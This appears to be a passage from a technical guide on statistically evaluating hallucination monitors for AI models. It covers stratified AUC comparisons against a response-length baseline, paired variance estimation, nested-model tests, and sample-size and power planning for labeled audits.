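If all answers within each stratum have the same baseline score, the baseline ties every pair. Its within-stratum AUC is then exactly 0.5 with no sampling error, so the comparison only tests whether the monitor's pooled AUC exceeds 0.5. In the constructed audit, with the stratum label as the baseline, the monitor's pooled AUC exceeds 0.5 by 0.115, or 4.0 standard errors.

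Word count is a harder baseline to beat, because answers within a stratum still differ in length. In the audit's four wide strata, length alone could match the monitor's pooled AUC. Even then, the monitor could add information, because two scores with the same AUC can rank quite different failures near the top.

If the failure rate rises steadily with length, a monitor that clearly beats length within wide strata almost certainly uses other information, because no function of length ranks failures better than length itself. This conclusion doesn't follow if the rate falls and then rises, because a monitor could then beat length just by giving high scores to both very short and very long answers. The hallucination rates in *HalluCXR*, the chest X-ray benchmark, fall and then rise with length.

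In narrow strata, the auditor should subtract the leftover length effect scaled down from wide strata, not length's observed AUC. The correction is only 0.007, and with 80 strata, subtracting the observed AUC would raise the standard error of the comparison from 0.032 to about 0.045 if the two scores are unrelated within strata.

### When another variable defines the strata

An auditor may instead want to compare a new monitor with an older one among answers of similar length, or a monitor with length among answers to the same type of question. Both scores then vary within strata. If $A_k$ and $B_k$ are their AUCs in stratum k, the estimand is

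$$\Delta=\sum_k w_k\,(A_k-B_k),$$

with the same weights for both scores.

The baseline's strength depends on which variable is held fixed. In *HalluCXR*, response length has an overall AUC of 0.782. Its AUC is similar, 0.765 to 0.798, within groups of X-rays that have similar numbers of findings. Within question types, its AUC is 0.789 for clinical reasoning, 0.645 for open-ended reports and 0.449 for yes/no questions. The hallucination rates for these types average about 95%, 87% and 33%, so yes/no questions get more than half of the pair weight, and length's pooled AUC is only about 0.55. Much of its overall AUC arises because yes/no questions get short answers, which are hallucinated less often. A monitor with a pooled AUC of 0.65 within question types would therefore beat length on the same measure, even though 0.65 is well below length's overall AUC.

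### The variance of a paired difference

Both scores rate the same cases, so their AUCs tend to rise and fall together from sample to sample. An unusually subtle failure lowers both, and much of its effect disappears from the difference. DeLong's method accounts for this if the auditor applies it to differences of placement values:

1. Calculate each case's placement value under both scores and subtract one from the other.
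2. In each stratum, take the sample variance of these differences among the failures and divide it by $m_k$. Do the same for the non-failures with $n_k$, and add the two results to get the variance $v_k$.
3. Combine the strata with $\sum_k w_k^2 v_k$.

For example, suppose Sudjianto and Liu's six cases form a single stratum, and a second score ranks them in this order: the failure originally scored 0.9, the non-failure originally scored 0.7, the other two failures, and the other two non-failures.

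| Case | Placement value, first score | Placement value, second score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Failure, 0.8 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Failure, 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Non-failure, 0.7 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Non-failure, 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Non-failure, 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The AUCs are 0.889 and 0.778, a difference of 0.111. The differences in each group have a sample variance of 0.037. Dividing each group's variance by 3 and adding the results gives 0.0247, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.157.

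The same result comes from the two separate variances and their covariance:

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B).$$

Here the variances are 0.0247 and 0.0617, and the covariance is 0.0309. Leaving out the covariance would give a standard error of 0.294, almost twice the correct one.

To see the effect in the constructed audit, suppose an older monitor has AUCs of 0.72, 0.64, 0.58 and 0.50 in the four length strata. Its pair-weighted AUC is 0.555, which is 0.059 below the new monitor's. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives the two pooled AUCs standard errors of 0.0291 and 0.0286. The precision of the difference depends on how strongly the two AUC estimates correlate over repeated samples:

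| Correlation | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.041 | −0.021 to 0.139 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.029 | 0.003 to 0.116 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.018 | 0.023 to 0.095 | 0.001 |

The auditor has to estimate the correlation from the individual cases, because it can't be recovered from two published AUCs and their standard errors. If the weights are random, the extra variance term has the same form as before, with the stratum differences in place of the stratum AUCs. It is negligible here because the four differences are all between 0.05 and 0.08.

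An alternative is a paired bootstrap, which computes both pooled AUCs on each resample and records their difference. For audits with several answers per prompt, *Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data* describes formulas that can replace resampling whole prompts, including Obuchowski's extension of DeLong's method.

### Overlapping intervals

The new monitor's 95% interval is 0.558 to 0.671 and the older one's is 0.498 to 0.612. Whether the monitors differ significantly also depends on the correlation between the two estimates, which these intervals don't show. With a correlation of 0.5 or 0.8, the difference is significant even though the intervals overlap. The difference is not significant if the correlation is zero, even though only the new monitor's interval excludes 0.5.

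Two 95% intervals stop overlapping when the gap between the estimates exceeds 1.96 times the sum of their standard errors. The standard error of the difference can't exceed that sum, so intervals that don't overlap establish a difference. But requiring no overlap is far too strict. When the standard errors are equal and the estimates have a correlation of 0.8, a gap about a third as large is significant.

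### How the overall comparison dilutes the difference

Overall AUCs can make a real difference look trivial. In the constructed audit, the monitor has an overall AUC of 0.825 and the stratum label has 0.803, a gap of 0.0225. The gap within strata is 0.1145. Both scores order all the between-stratum pairs identically, so only the 19.7% of pairs within strata can contribute to the overall gap:

$$0.1145\times 0.197=0.0225.$$

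The smaller gap is about as strong evidence as the larger one. Both gaps come from the same 2,307.5 extra pairs that the monitor orders correctly, divided by 20,150 within strata and by 102,400 overall. If the numbers of failures and non-failures in each stratum are fixed, the standard error shrinks in the same proportion as the gap, from 0.0286 to 0.0056, and z is 4.0 for both. If those numbers vary from sample to sample, z is 3.9 within strata and 3.8 overall.

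Someone who compares the two overall AUCs without pairing them would miss the difference. The 95% intervals overlap, running from 0.792 to 0.858 for the monitor and from 0.768 to 0.837 for the label. Treating the AUCs as independent gives a z of only 0.9, because it ignores their correlation of about 0.94.

These results depend on the monitor keeping the strata in exactly the order of the label. Real monitors don't, and the overall gap is then

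$$w\,(\text{gap within strata})+(1-w)\,(\text{gap between strata}),$$

where w is 0.197 in the audit. The gap between strata has four times the weight. If the monitor ordered 84.9% of the between-stratum pairs correctly instead of 87.7%, its overall AUC would only equal the label's, and its advantage within strata would be invisible.

### Two comparisons of hallucination detectors

*Actionable Hallucination Detection* compares two ways to detect when an AI agent fills in details its user never gave, such as the date of a flight. The "critic" is a small trained addition to the agent's own language model that reads the model's internal states. The "judge" is a separate model of similar size, trained on the same 16,000 examples, that reads only the text. The researchers sorted 303 tool calls (structured commands to other software) by length and computed each method's AUC within each quarter.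 A failure is a call with an invented detail or the wrong tool. The counts in the table are calculated from the published failure rates, and each ± is one bootstrap standard deviation.

| Length in characters | Failures / non-failures | Critic's AUC | Judge's AUC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 89 | 34 / 42 | 0.966 ± 0.018 | 0.894 ± 0.042 | 0.072 |
| 90 to 127 | 45 / 29 | 0.965 ± 0.023 | 0.926 ± 0.029 | 0.039 |
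| 128 to 173 | 45 / 32 | 0.980 ± 0.016 | 0.968 ± 0.019 | 0.012 |
| 174 to 853 | 53 / 23 | 0.955 ± 0.025 | 0.903 ± 0.040 | 0.052 |

The critic does better in every quarter, and the researchers conclude that its advantage doesn't come from length. No single quarter shows the advantage convincingly, since none of the four differences would exceed 1.6 standard errors if the two AUCs were independent. Pooling the quarters with pair weights gives stronger evidence. The pooled AUCs are 0.967 and 0.924, and under independence the difference of 0.043 has a standard error of 0.020 and a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.082.

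Two detectors that do poorly on the same calls would have positively correlated AUCs, so a paired interval would probably be narrower than an unpaired one. The published standard deviations don't include this correlation, and the normal approximation is rough for AUCs this close to 1. The pooled evidence favors the critic, but a paired analysis would be more conclusive.

The 31 calls in the unresolved longest tenth are also in the last quarter, so they aren't an additional stratum. Among these calls, the two AUC estimates differ by 0.062, with a standard error of 0.133 if the estimates are independent. They would need a correlation of about 0.98 for the difference to be significant.

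*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* uses a paired comparison. The study tests 46 uncertainty scores, and its length analysis uses 1,959 responses for each of three models from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked statements that the supplied documents don't support. The researchers computed the AUCs of an uncertainty score and of the token count on the same 1,000 bootstrap resamples and took the 95% percentile interval of the difference. They note that the intervals are not adjusted for multiple comparisons. If none of 45 scores differed from length, about two of the intervals would still be expected to exclude zero. The resampling also treats prompts based on the same source document as independent.

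These intervals compare overall AUCs. Separately, the researchers split the responses into five length groups, within which the token count had a mean AUC of 0.54 to 0.57. They describe this as close to chance, but an uncertainty score still has to exceed it.

The overall and within-group results can point in opposite directions:

- On Mistral 7B, maximum sequence probability, which measures how improbable the whole response was to the model, has an overall AUC of 0.76, against 0.70 for length. Its AUCs in the five groups range from 0.64 to 0.75, so it clearly adds to length.
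- On Llama 2 13B, the same score has an overall AUC of 0.63, but within length groups it is near or below chance. Like TokUR, it adds up a quantity over tokens and so tends to rise with length. Perplexity, which averages instead, has an overall AUC of only 0.35 on this model.
- AttentionScore, which is based on the model's attention weights, loses to length overall on Llama 2 13B, by 0.69 to 0.75. Its AUC rises from 0.50 in the shortest group to 0.77 in the longest, so among long responses it is probably the better score.

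The same resamples could give an interval for the pooled difference within length groups, which would show directly whether AttentionScore's advantage among long responses outweighs its weakness among short ones.

### Adding the monitor to a fitted model

Many studies measure how much a new score adds to a baseline. They fit one model with the baseline alone and another with both, then compare the AUCs of the predictions. *HalluCXR* does this with logistic regression. With length as the only input, the five-fold cross-validated AUC is 0.843. Adding the model's stated confidence, the question type and the complexity of the X-ray raises it to 0.858. *HalluCXR* concludes from this gain of 0.015 that length captures most of the predictable risk.

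The gain is reported without a confidence interval or significance test. The 15,408 responses all concern 856 X-rays from 220 patients, so an interval should be computed by resampling patients. The baseline's AUC of 0.843 is also puzzling. A logistic model with length as its only input ranks responses in the same order as length does, so its AUC should be close to the 0.782 reported for length. The 0.843 may come from a different set of responses, perhaps those with a readable confidence value.

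The other inputs could still be useful among responses of similar length even if the gain were estimated precisely at 0.015, because the gain is diluted like any overall difference. In the constructed audit, if scores within each stratum were normally distributed with equal spread, the best possible combination of the monitor and the stratum label would have an AUC of about 0.830. That is only 0.027 above the label alone, although the monitor has an AUC of 0.80 among the shortest answers. The gain measures how much better a single ranking of all the answers would be, which is what matters if reviewers work from one list.

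### Nested models fitted and tested on the same data

Two models are nested if the larger one contains all the inputs of the smaller one. Researchers often fit both models to a dataset, calculate their AUCs on the same data, and test the gain with DeLong's paired method. Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2012) criticize this practice in *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models*. Seshan, Gonen and Begg, in *Comparing ROC curves derived from regression models*, show that the test statistic and its estimated variance are seriously biased. In simulations, a useless new input is significant far less often than the nominal 5%, and the test often misses useful inputs.

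The problem comes from the fitted coefficients. If the monitor adds nothing, its true coefficient is zero, and the two models' rankings of the cases converge as the sample grows. In a sample of N cases, the fitted coefficient differs from zero by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt N$. Because the AUC is at its maximum when the coefficients are right, a small error changes it only in proportion to the square of the error, or $1/N$. DeLong's standard error for the difference in AUC also shrinks like $1/N$, because the two models rank the cases increasingly alike. The ratio of the difference to its standard error therefore does not approach a normal distribution, however large the sample.

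*Inference For The Difference In The Area Under The ROC Curve* (Heller, Seshan and colleagues, 2017) derives the correct distribution of the gain in AUC from new inputs for models whose coefficients maximize the AUC. When the new inputs are useless, 2N times the gain approximately follows a weighted sum of squared standard normal variables. This sum can't be negative, and neither can the gain, because a model that maximizes the AUC on its own data can't do worse with more inputs.

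Statisticians disagreed about what the failure implied. In *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, Vickers, Cronin and Begg recommend a single test of the new input's contribution to the regression. This can be a Wald test, which divides the coefficient by its standard error, or a likelihood ratio test, which measures how much better the larger model fits. They point out that also requiring a significant AUC gain only reduces the power to detect an improvement.

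Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, dispute the conclusion that comparing AUCs is inherently a weak method. DeLong's method assumes that the scores are fixed and that the test cases were not used to fit them. When Chen and colleagues simulated two fixed scores under these conditions, with 50 to 200 cases per class, false positive rates were close to 5%. This holds whether or not the models are nested.

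Their simulations also show that the regression tests can give too many false positives in small samples. With 30 positive cases, 60 negative ones and 16 inputs, the false positive rate was 10.3% for the likelihood ratio test and 7.8% for the Wald test. An exact test of the AUC gain, which requires normally distributed inputs, had a rate of 5.0%. With 480 cases per class, all three rates were between 5.1% and 5.5%.

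Chen, Samuelson and colleagues have the better of this argument: the fault lies in reusing the data, not in the AUC. An auditor who wants to test the gain can fit both models on one part of the data, freeze them, and apply the paired method to the rest. Two remedies are available when there is too little data to split:

- Saha-Chaudhuri, Cheung and Katki, in an abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, propose a permutation test for the gain. In their simulations with small to moderate samples, its false positive rate and power were comparable to those of the likelihood ratio and Wald tests.
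- Heller and colleagues give an interval for models in which the new input does contribute. They calculate the interval for the square root of the gain and square its ends, replacing a negative lower limit with zero. In simulations with 500 cases, this had accurate coverage, while the ordinary interval did not when the gain was small.

The size of a gain in AUC matters as well as its significance. In the data Heller and colleagues analyze from 206 patients with pancreatic cysts, recent weight loss predicted high-risk lesions after adjustment for three known signs (p = 0.006), but adding it to the model raised the AUC only from 0.794 to 0.813.

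A regression test also depends on modeling the baseline correctly. If the failure rate rises steeply with length at first and then levels off, but the model allows only a steady rise in the log-odds, a monitor that merely tracks length can get a significant coefficient by correcting the curve. Narrow strata make no assumption about the curve's shape. The within-stratum comparison also doesn't fit a combination of the two scores, so it avoids the nested-model problem, provided the monitor wasn't trained on the audited answers.

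## How many labeled failures does an audit need?

The constructed audit's 160 failures are enough to reliably detect a monitor with a pooled within-stratum AUC of about 0.58. Detecting one with an AUC of 0.55 would take about 418 failures. An auditor can calculate these numbers before computing any scores, because a test against 0.5 depends mainly on how many failures and non-failures each stratum holds. To compare two monitors, the auditor also has to guess how similar their scores are.

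### Power and the smallest detectable difference

The *significance level* is the probability that a test finds an effect when there is none, and it is usually 5%. *Power* is the probability that the test finds a real effect of a given size, and planners usually aim for 80%. The *smallest detectable difference* is the effect size at which the test reaches that power.

At the two-sided 5% level, a pooled AUC is significant when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from 0.5. If the true AUC were 1.96 standard errors above 0.5, only half of audits would reach significance, because the estimate falls below the true value half the time. For 80% power, the true AUC has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, so the smallest detectable difference from 0.5 is 2.80 standard errors.

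The audit's null standard error is 0.0288, so the smallest detectable difference is 0.081. An observed AUC of 0.557 would be significant, but a monitor whose true AUC is 0.557 would reach significance only half the time. Low power also inflates the estimates that reach significance. If the true AUC were 0.53, about 18% of such audits would reach significance, and nearly all of those would have an observed AUC of at least 0.557, almost twice as far from 0.5 as the true AUC.

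### Why failures set the limit

For a single large stratum, the null variance of the AUC is approximately

$$\frac{1}{12}\left(\frac1m+\frac1n\right).$$

When non-failures are plentiful, 1/n is close to zero and only the failures matter. Setting the difference d = A − 0.5 equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for m gives

$$m=\frac{2.80^2}{12\,d^2}\approx\frac{0.654}{d^2}.$$

With c non-failures per failure, the requirement grows by the factor 1 + 1/c. The table shows the number of failures for 80% power.

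| Non-failures per failure | AUC 0.55 | AUC 0.60 | AUC 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524 | 131 | 59 |
| 2 | 393 | 99 | 44 |
| 4 | 328 | 82 | 37 |
| 10 | 288 | 72 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 262 | 66 | 30 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many failures, while adding non-failures can at most halve the number of failures needed. *Limited Incremental Value of Six Haemogram-Derived Inflammatory Indices for Detecting Endometrial Carcinoma* had 136 cases and used only two controls per case because more would have added cost without much precision. Going from two to four would still cut the null variance by 17%, so the right ratio depends on what a control costs. An audit that labels random answers and finds few failures gets its non-failures without extra labeling.

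The rule agrees with published sample-size calculations. For example, *A Mobile App for Identifying Individuals With Undiagnosed Diabetes and Prediabetes* assumed an AUC of 0.70 and about six negatives per positive, and its software calculated a sample of 133 people, 19 of them positive. The rule also gives 19 positives.

A study of HIV vaccine recipients had too few cases to tell whether either of two immune markers predicted infection better than chance. Huang (2016), in *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers with respect to the area under the receiver*, reanalyzed the markers from a trial in Thailand, measured in 41 people who later became infected and about five times as many who did not. By the rule, a study of this size can reliably detect an AUC of about 0.64. The markers had AUCs of 0.588 and 0.589, and both 95% intervals included 0.5.

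The rule assumes that the pooled AUC is normally distributed, that the answers are independent, and that the variance is the same at the true AUC as at 0.5. The last assumption has little effect on the required number of failures when the true AUC is near 0.5. For an AUC of 0.60 and many non-failures, using the Hanley–McNeil variance at the true AUC gives 67 failures instead of 66, and assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread gives 65. When the rule gives fewer than about 20 failures, the auditor should check the power by simulation.

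Raising the power to 90% takes 34% more labeled failures. Testing ten monitors takes 70% more if each is tested at a significance level of 0.5% to keep the chance of any false positive below 5%.

### Adjusting for uneven strata

With van Elteren weights, the null variance of the pooled AUC is

$$\frac{1}{12\,S},\qquad S=\sum_k\frac{m_k n_k}{N_k+1}.$$

S replaces the number of failures in the rule, so S must be at least $0.654/d^2$. Each failure adds to S roughly the fraction of its stratum's cases that are non-failures. In the constructed audit, S is 100.2, so the 160 failures give about as much precision as 100 failures would with unlimited non-failures.

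If a new audit keeps the same proportions, an AUC of 0.60 requires about 105 failures (160 × 65.4/100.2), which means labeling 525 answers. An AUC of 0.55 requires about 418 failures and 2,090 answers. With 80 narrow strata instead of four, the standard error is about 12% higher, so an AUC of 0.60 requires about 130 failures instead of 105.

Other weights change the requirement, sometimes severely:

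| Weights | Smallest detectable pooled AUC with 160 failures | Failures for an AUC of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair, van Elteren | 0.581 | 105 |
| Failure | 0.583 | 112 |
| Equal | 0.616 | 216 |
| Deployment mix of answers (40%, 30%, 20%, 10%) | 0.664 | 429 |

A monitor's pooled AUC also depends on the weights, so these figures alone don't show which scheme has more power. The constructed monitor has a pooled AUC of 0.675 with equal weights and 0.615 with pair weights, which is above the threshold in both cases.

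A claim about a single stratum requires enough failures within that stratum. The longest stratum has 100 failures and 100 non-failures, enough to detect an AUC of 0.61. The monitor's AUC there is 0.55, and showing that this is better than chance would take about 524 of each.

The number of failures also varies by chance. If 20% of answers are failures, a random sample of 525 answers contains fewer than 105 failures almost half the time. Labeling about 590 gives a 90% chance of finding at least 105. If the audit takes four answers per prompt, and their contributions to the AUC have a correlation of 0.11, it needs about 140 failures instead of 105.

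### Detecting a difference between two monitors

When non-failures are plentiful, each monitor's AUC has a variance of about V/m, where V is the variance of the failures' placement values. Let r be the correlation between the two AUC estimates over repeated samples. If both monitors have the same V, the difference between their AUCs has the variance 2V(1 − r)/m, and 80% power requires

$$m=\frac{2.80^2\cdot 2V(1-r)}{d^2}.$$

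Under the Hanley–McNeil assumptions, V is 0.090 at an AUC of 0.65 and 0.086 at 0.70. Averaging these two values of V gives $m\approx 1.38(1-r)/d^2$, where d is now the difference between the two AUCs.

| Correlation of the AUC estimates | Failures for a difference of 0.05 | Failures for a difference of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 552 | 138 |
| 0.5 | 276 | 69 |
| 0.8 | 111 | 28 |

If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the 1.38 falls to about 1.10, and the 276 failures become 221. Uneven strata increase the number needed. At the constructed audit's proportions and a correlation of 0.5, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 420 failures. With 160 failures, the audit can detect a difference of about 0.08, so it had only slightly better than even odds of detecting the 0.059 difference between its new and older monitors.

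The correlation r is the hardest input to guess. It depends on how strongly the two scores correlate within each stratum, among failures and among non-failures separately. The correlation over all the answers can be much higher if both scores rise with length. Shu and Zou (2022), in *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies*, used simulation to convert correlations between scores into correlations between AUC estimates, for two tests whose AUCs differed by 0.2. When the scores had correlations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and equal spread in both classes, the AUC estimates had correlations of about 0.15, 0.42 and 0.71. The drop is smaller for AUCs near 0.5 and normally distributed scores, where a score correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.48.

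Assuming a correlation of zero is safe but increases the required sample size. In a worked example by Shu and Zou, two methods for diagnosing poor blood flow to the heart have AUCs of 0.80 and 0.92. If the AUC estimates have a correlation of 0.8, a study needs 127 patients for an 80% chance that the lower confidence limit for the difference is above 0.05. If the planner assumes zero correlation, the study needs 434.

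Several tools do these calculations, with different inputs:

- MedCalc's *Sample size*, a manual page for a statistics program, takes two AUCs and the rank correlation of the scores in each class. For AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90, rank correlations of 0.4, and two negatives per positive, it asks for 133 positives and 266 negatives.
- Jung (2024), in *Sample size calculation for comparing two ROC curves*, needs the two AUCs, the correlation between the scores, the share of cases, the significance level and the power.
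- pROC's *Sample size and power computation for ROC curves* describes a function that solves for whichever quantity the user leaves out. For paired scores, it can estimate the variances and the covariance from pilot data with DeLong's method. It doesn't handle AUCs from two separate samples.

None of these tools accounts for strata. When planning a test of one AUC, pROC also assumes equal numbers of cases and controls unless the user sets another ratio. If non-failures are plentiful, this default would double the estimated number of failures needed.

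*A Dunnett-Type Test and Its Sample Size Calculation for Comparing K ROC* (Jung, 2024) extends the method to several new scores. In its example, an existing score has an AUC of 0.70 and two new ones have AUCs of 0.80, and the test limits the chance of any false discovery to 5%, one-sided. The formula gives 92 cases and 92 controls for an 80% chance of finding at least one improvement. In 5,000 simulated studies of that size, the power was 88.8%, so the formula gave a larger sample than necessary. Jung suggests finding the size by simulation when accuracy matters.

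### How much the variance formula matters

All formulas for the variance of an AUC away from 0.5 assume something about the score distributions. Hanley and McNeil assumed exponential distributions. A widely used formula by Obuchowski assumes normal ones. With h as the normal quantile of the AUC, and c non-failures per failure, it is

$$v=\frac{0.0099\,e^{-h^2}}{m}\left[10h^2+8+\frac{2h^2+8}{c}\right].$$

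Shu and Zou find that it overstates the variance and propose a more accurate formula that also uses the ratio of the two classes' standard deviations. Blume (2009), in *Bounding Sample Size Projections for the Area Under a ROC Curve*, warns that sample size projections are very sensitive to assumptions about the variance.

At the other extreme is a bound that holds for any continuous score distributions. Cortes and Mohri, in *Confidence Intervals for the Area under the ROC Curve*, give it as

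$$v_{\max}=\frac{A(1-A)}{\min(m,n)}.$$

The earlier example, in which each of the five failures scores either above or below all the non-failures, reaches this maximum. The next table shows how many failures each formula requires for a 95% interval of ±0.05 when non-failures are plentiful.

| True AUC | Normal scores, equal spread | Obuchowski | Hanley–McNeil | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 122 | 124 | 139 | 369 |
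| 0.70 | 103 | 125 | 133 | 323 |
| 0.80 | 73 | 113 | 110 | 246 |
| 0.90 | 35 | 72 | 66 | 139 |

The first three columns are close enough for planning at the modest AUCs typical within strata. At an AUC of 0.90, both standard formulas give about twice the number of failures that normal scores require.

The worst case is usually too pessimistic. For an AUC of 0.60, it would triple the number of failures needed for a test against 0.5, from 66 to 197. But it is a useful warning if the monitor catches some kinds of failure perfectly and misses others completely. Kottas and colleagues cite a smaller maximum, about two thirds of the general one, for classes of equal size when the probability of failure rises steadily with the score.

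Cortes and Mohri also compared Hanley–McNeil standard errors with standard errors estimated from six datasets. On one dataset the estimate from the data was 0.044 and the formula gave 0.027; on another the estimate was 0.009 and the formula gave 0.016. The comparison is weak evidence about how far off the formula is, because the estimate from the data exceeds the theoretical maximum in four of the six datasets. Their own method averages over all rankings that produce a given number of classification errors, which avoids choosing a score distribution but treats those rankings as equally likely.

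An auditor still needs a normal approximation to turn even the worst-case variance into an interval. *A Large Deviation Bound for the Area Under the ROC Curve* (Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues, 2004) derives a distribution-free bound on the error directly. A bound of this kind follows from the fact that changing one failure's score moves the AUC by at most 1/m, where m is the number of failures. With unlimited non-failures, this bound requires 738 failures to guarantee that the estimate is within 0.05 of the true AUC with 95% probability.

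### Planning by interval width

An auditor who wants to estimate how good a monitor is, not just whether it beats chance, can choose the number of failures to reach a target interval width. Under the Hanley–McNeil assumptions, with plentiful non-failures and an AUC of 0.60 to 0.65, a 95% interval of ±h requires about $0.346/h^2$ failures. This is 139 for ±0.05 and 385 for ±0.03. At the constructed audit's proportions, the requirements rise to about 200 and 560.

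For a single AUC without strata, the web calculator *Calculate the sample size necessary to estimate an AUROC* solves the full Hanley–McNeil formula for the total sample size. If 20% of answers are failures and the AUC is 0.65, an interval of ±0.05 requires 803 answers, about 161 of them failures.

Planning by width also makes sense when the number of failures is already fixed, as it is for an auditor with a fixed archive of incidents. The endometrial study, for example, used every eligible case in a hospital archive, so its researchers reported the expected precision instead of a power calculation. With 136 cases and 272 controls, they expected a half-width of 0.059 at an AUC of 0.60 and 0.040 at 0.88.

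If the sample size is chosen from the average width of the confidence interval, there is about an even chance that the lower limit will be lower than hoped. Shu and Zou instead choose the sample size for *assurance*, the probability that the lower limit exceeds a stated value. Their formula puts the AUC and the desired limit on the logit scale. For a heart test with a true AUC of 0.92, an 80% chance of a lower limit above 0.80 requires 93 patients, and a 90% chance requires 125.

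Assurance requires more failures when the stated value is close to the true AUC. Under the Hanley–McNeil assumptions, an audit of a monitor with an AUC of 0.65 needs about 300 failures for an 80% chance that the lower limit exceeds 0.60, but only 30 for the same chance that it exceeds 0.5.

### Simulating power from pilot data

Simulation can include the strata, ties, shared prompts and random failure counts that the formulas leave out. A small labeled pilot provides realistic inputs:

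1. From the pilot, estimate each stratum's failure rate, the distribution of non-failure scores, and, for two monitors, the correlation of their scores within each class.
2. Choose the smallest AUC in each stratum that would be worth detecting. The pilot's own AUC is a poor choice because it is noisy, and auditors tend to continue with monitors that did well by chance.
3. Simulate an audit of the planned size. Draw the number of failures in each stratum at random, take non-failure scores from the pilot, and create failure scores that give the chosen AUC. One way is to convert scores to a normal scale using their ranks among the pilot's non-failures, then shift the failures upward by $\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(A_k)$.
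4. Run the complete planned analysis, including any rule for merging strata.
5. Repeat 5,000 times. The share of significant results is the power, with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points.
6. Run the simulation again with identical score distributions for failures and non-failures. About 5% of the results should be significant.
7. Change the number of answers until the power reaches 80%.

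Ratings and shared prompts need the same adjustments as in the earlier coverage simulation. The auditor can also draw whole prompts from the pilot.

A pilot gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If 20 of 100 pilot answers are failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%, so finding 105 failures could take between about 360 and 800 labels. An auditor can handle this by labeling until each stratum has its planned number of failures, provided nobody looks at the monitor's AUC before then.

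When a pilot gives the variance directly, the auditor can scale it by the ratio of the sample sizes. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) does this for studies in which several radiologists read the same scans. The program keeps the pilot's ratio of abnormal to normal cases, which is 45 to 69 in the paper's example. A pilot enriched with failures would therefore give the wrong variance for a random audit, unless the auditor scales the failures' and non-failures' parts of the variance separately.

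### Dividing labels among the strata

The best way to divide a labeling budget depends on the weights. Near an AUC of 0.5, a stratum with $L_k$ labeled answers and failure rate $p_k$ has a variance of about $1/\big(12L_kp_k(1-p_k)\big)$. If the auditor fixes the weights $q_k$ in advance, the pooled variance is smallest when

$$L_k\propto\frac{q_k}{\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}}.$$

For 800 labels and the deployment mix of answers, this rule moves most of the work to short answers:

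| Stratum | Weight | Failure rate | Labels, equal split | Labels, best split | Expected failures, best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 40% | 2.5% | 200 | 466 | 11.7 |
| 2 | 30% | 7.5% | 200 | 207 | 15.5 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 200 | 91 | 18.2 |
| 4 (longest) | 10% | 50% | 200 | 36 | 18.0 |

The best split yields about 63 failures instead of 160, but it lowers the null standard error from 0.058 to 0.045 and the smallest detectable AUC from 0.66 to 0.63 because more of the failures are in the stratum with the largest weight. To calculate this split, the auditor needs rough failure rates, which an earlier audit or a pilot can supply. The interval still needs the small-sample precautions described earlier, because the stratum with the largest weight has only about 12 failures.

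If the auditor only wants to know whether the monitor has any information beyond length, concentrating labels where failures are common helps only if the monitor works equally well there and elsewhere. A label in the longest stratum contributes ten times as much to S as one in the shortest, but the constructed monitor's AUC is lowest among the longest answers, at 0.55. With 800 labels, an audit would detect that AUC about 69% of the time if the labels were all from that stratum, and would detect the pooled AUC of 0.615 about 98% of the time if they were spread equally over the four strata.

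Labeling strata at different rates changes any weights that depend on counts, but each stratum's AUC stays unbiased if the auditor chooses answers at random within that stratum. With the best split in the table and the same four stratum AUCs, the pair-weighted average would rise from 0.615 to 0.742, and the failure-weighted average from 0.597 to 0.661. The auditor can correct this by dividing each stratum's counts of failures and non-failures by its labeling rate before calculating the weights.

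### Choosing answers by the monitor's score

Auditors often label the answers a monitor scores highest, because they expect more failures there. This biases the AUC, even within a stratum. Suppose a stratum has 2,000 answers and the monitor rates each as low, middle or high. The auditor labels every low and high answer but only a tenth of the middle ones.

| Rating | Answers | Failures among them | Labeled answers | Labeled failures | Weight per label |
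|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 40 | 200 | 40 | 1 |
| Middle | 1,600 | 150 | 160 | 15 | 10 |
| Low | 200 | 10 | 200 | 10 | 1 |

The monitor's AUC over all 2,000 answers is 0.575. It rises to 0.668 over the 560 labeled answers because the sample leaves out most of the middle answers, which the monitor can't tell apart.

The remedy is *inverse-probability weighting*, which counts each labeled answer as many times as the number of answers it stands for. If answer i had a probability $\pi_i$ of being chosen for labeling, the weighted AUC in a stratum is

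$$\hat A_k=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j \dfrac{1}{\pi_i\pi_j}\Big[\mathbf 1(X_i>Y_j)+\tfrac12\mathbf 1(X_i=Y_j)\Big]}{\sum_i\sum_j \dfrac{1}{\pi_i\pi_j}}.$$

In the example, the weights of 1 and 10 bring the AUC back to 0.575.

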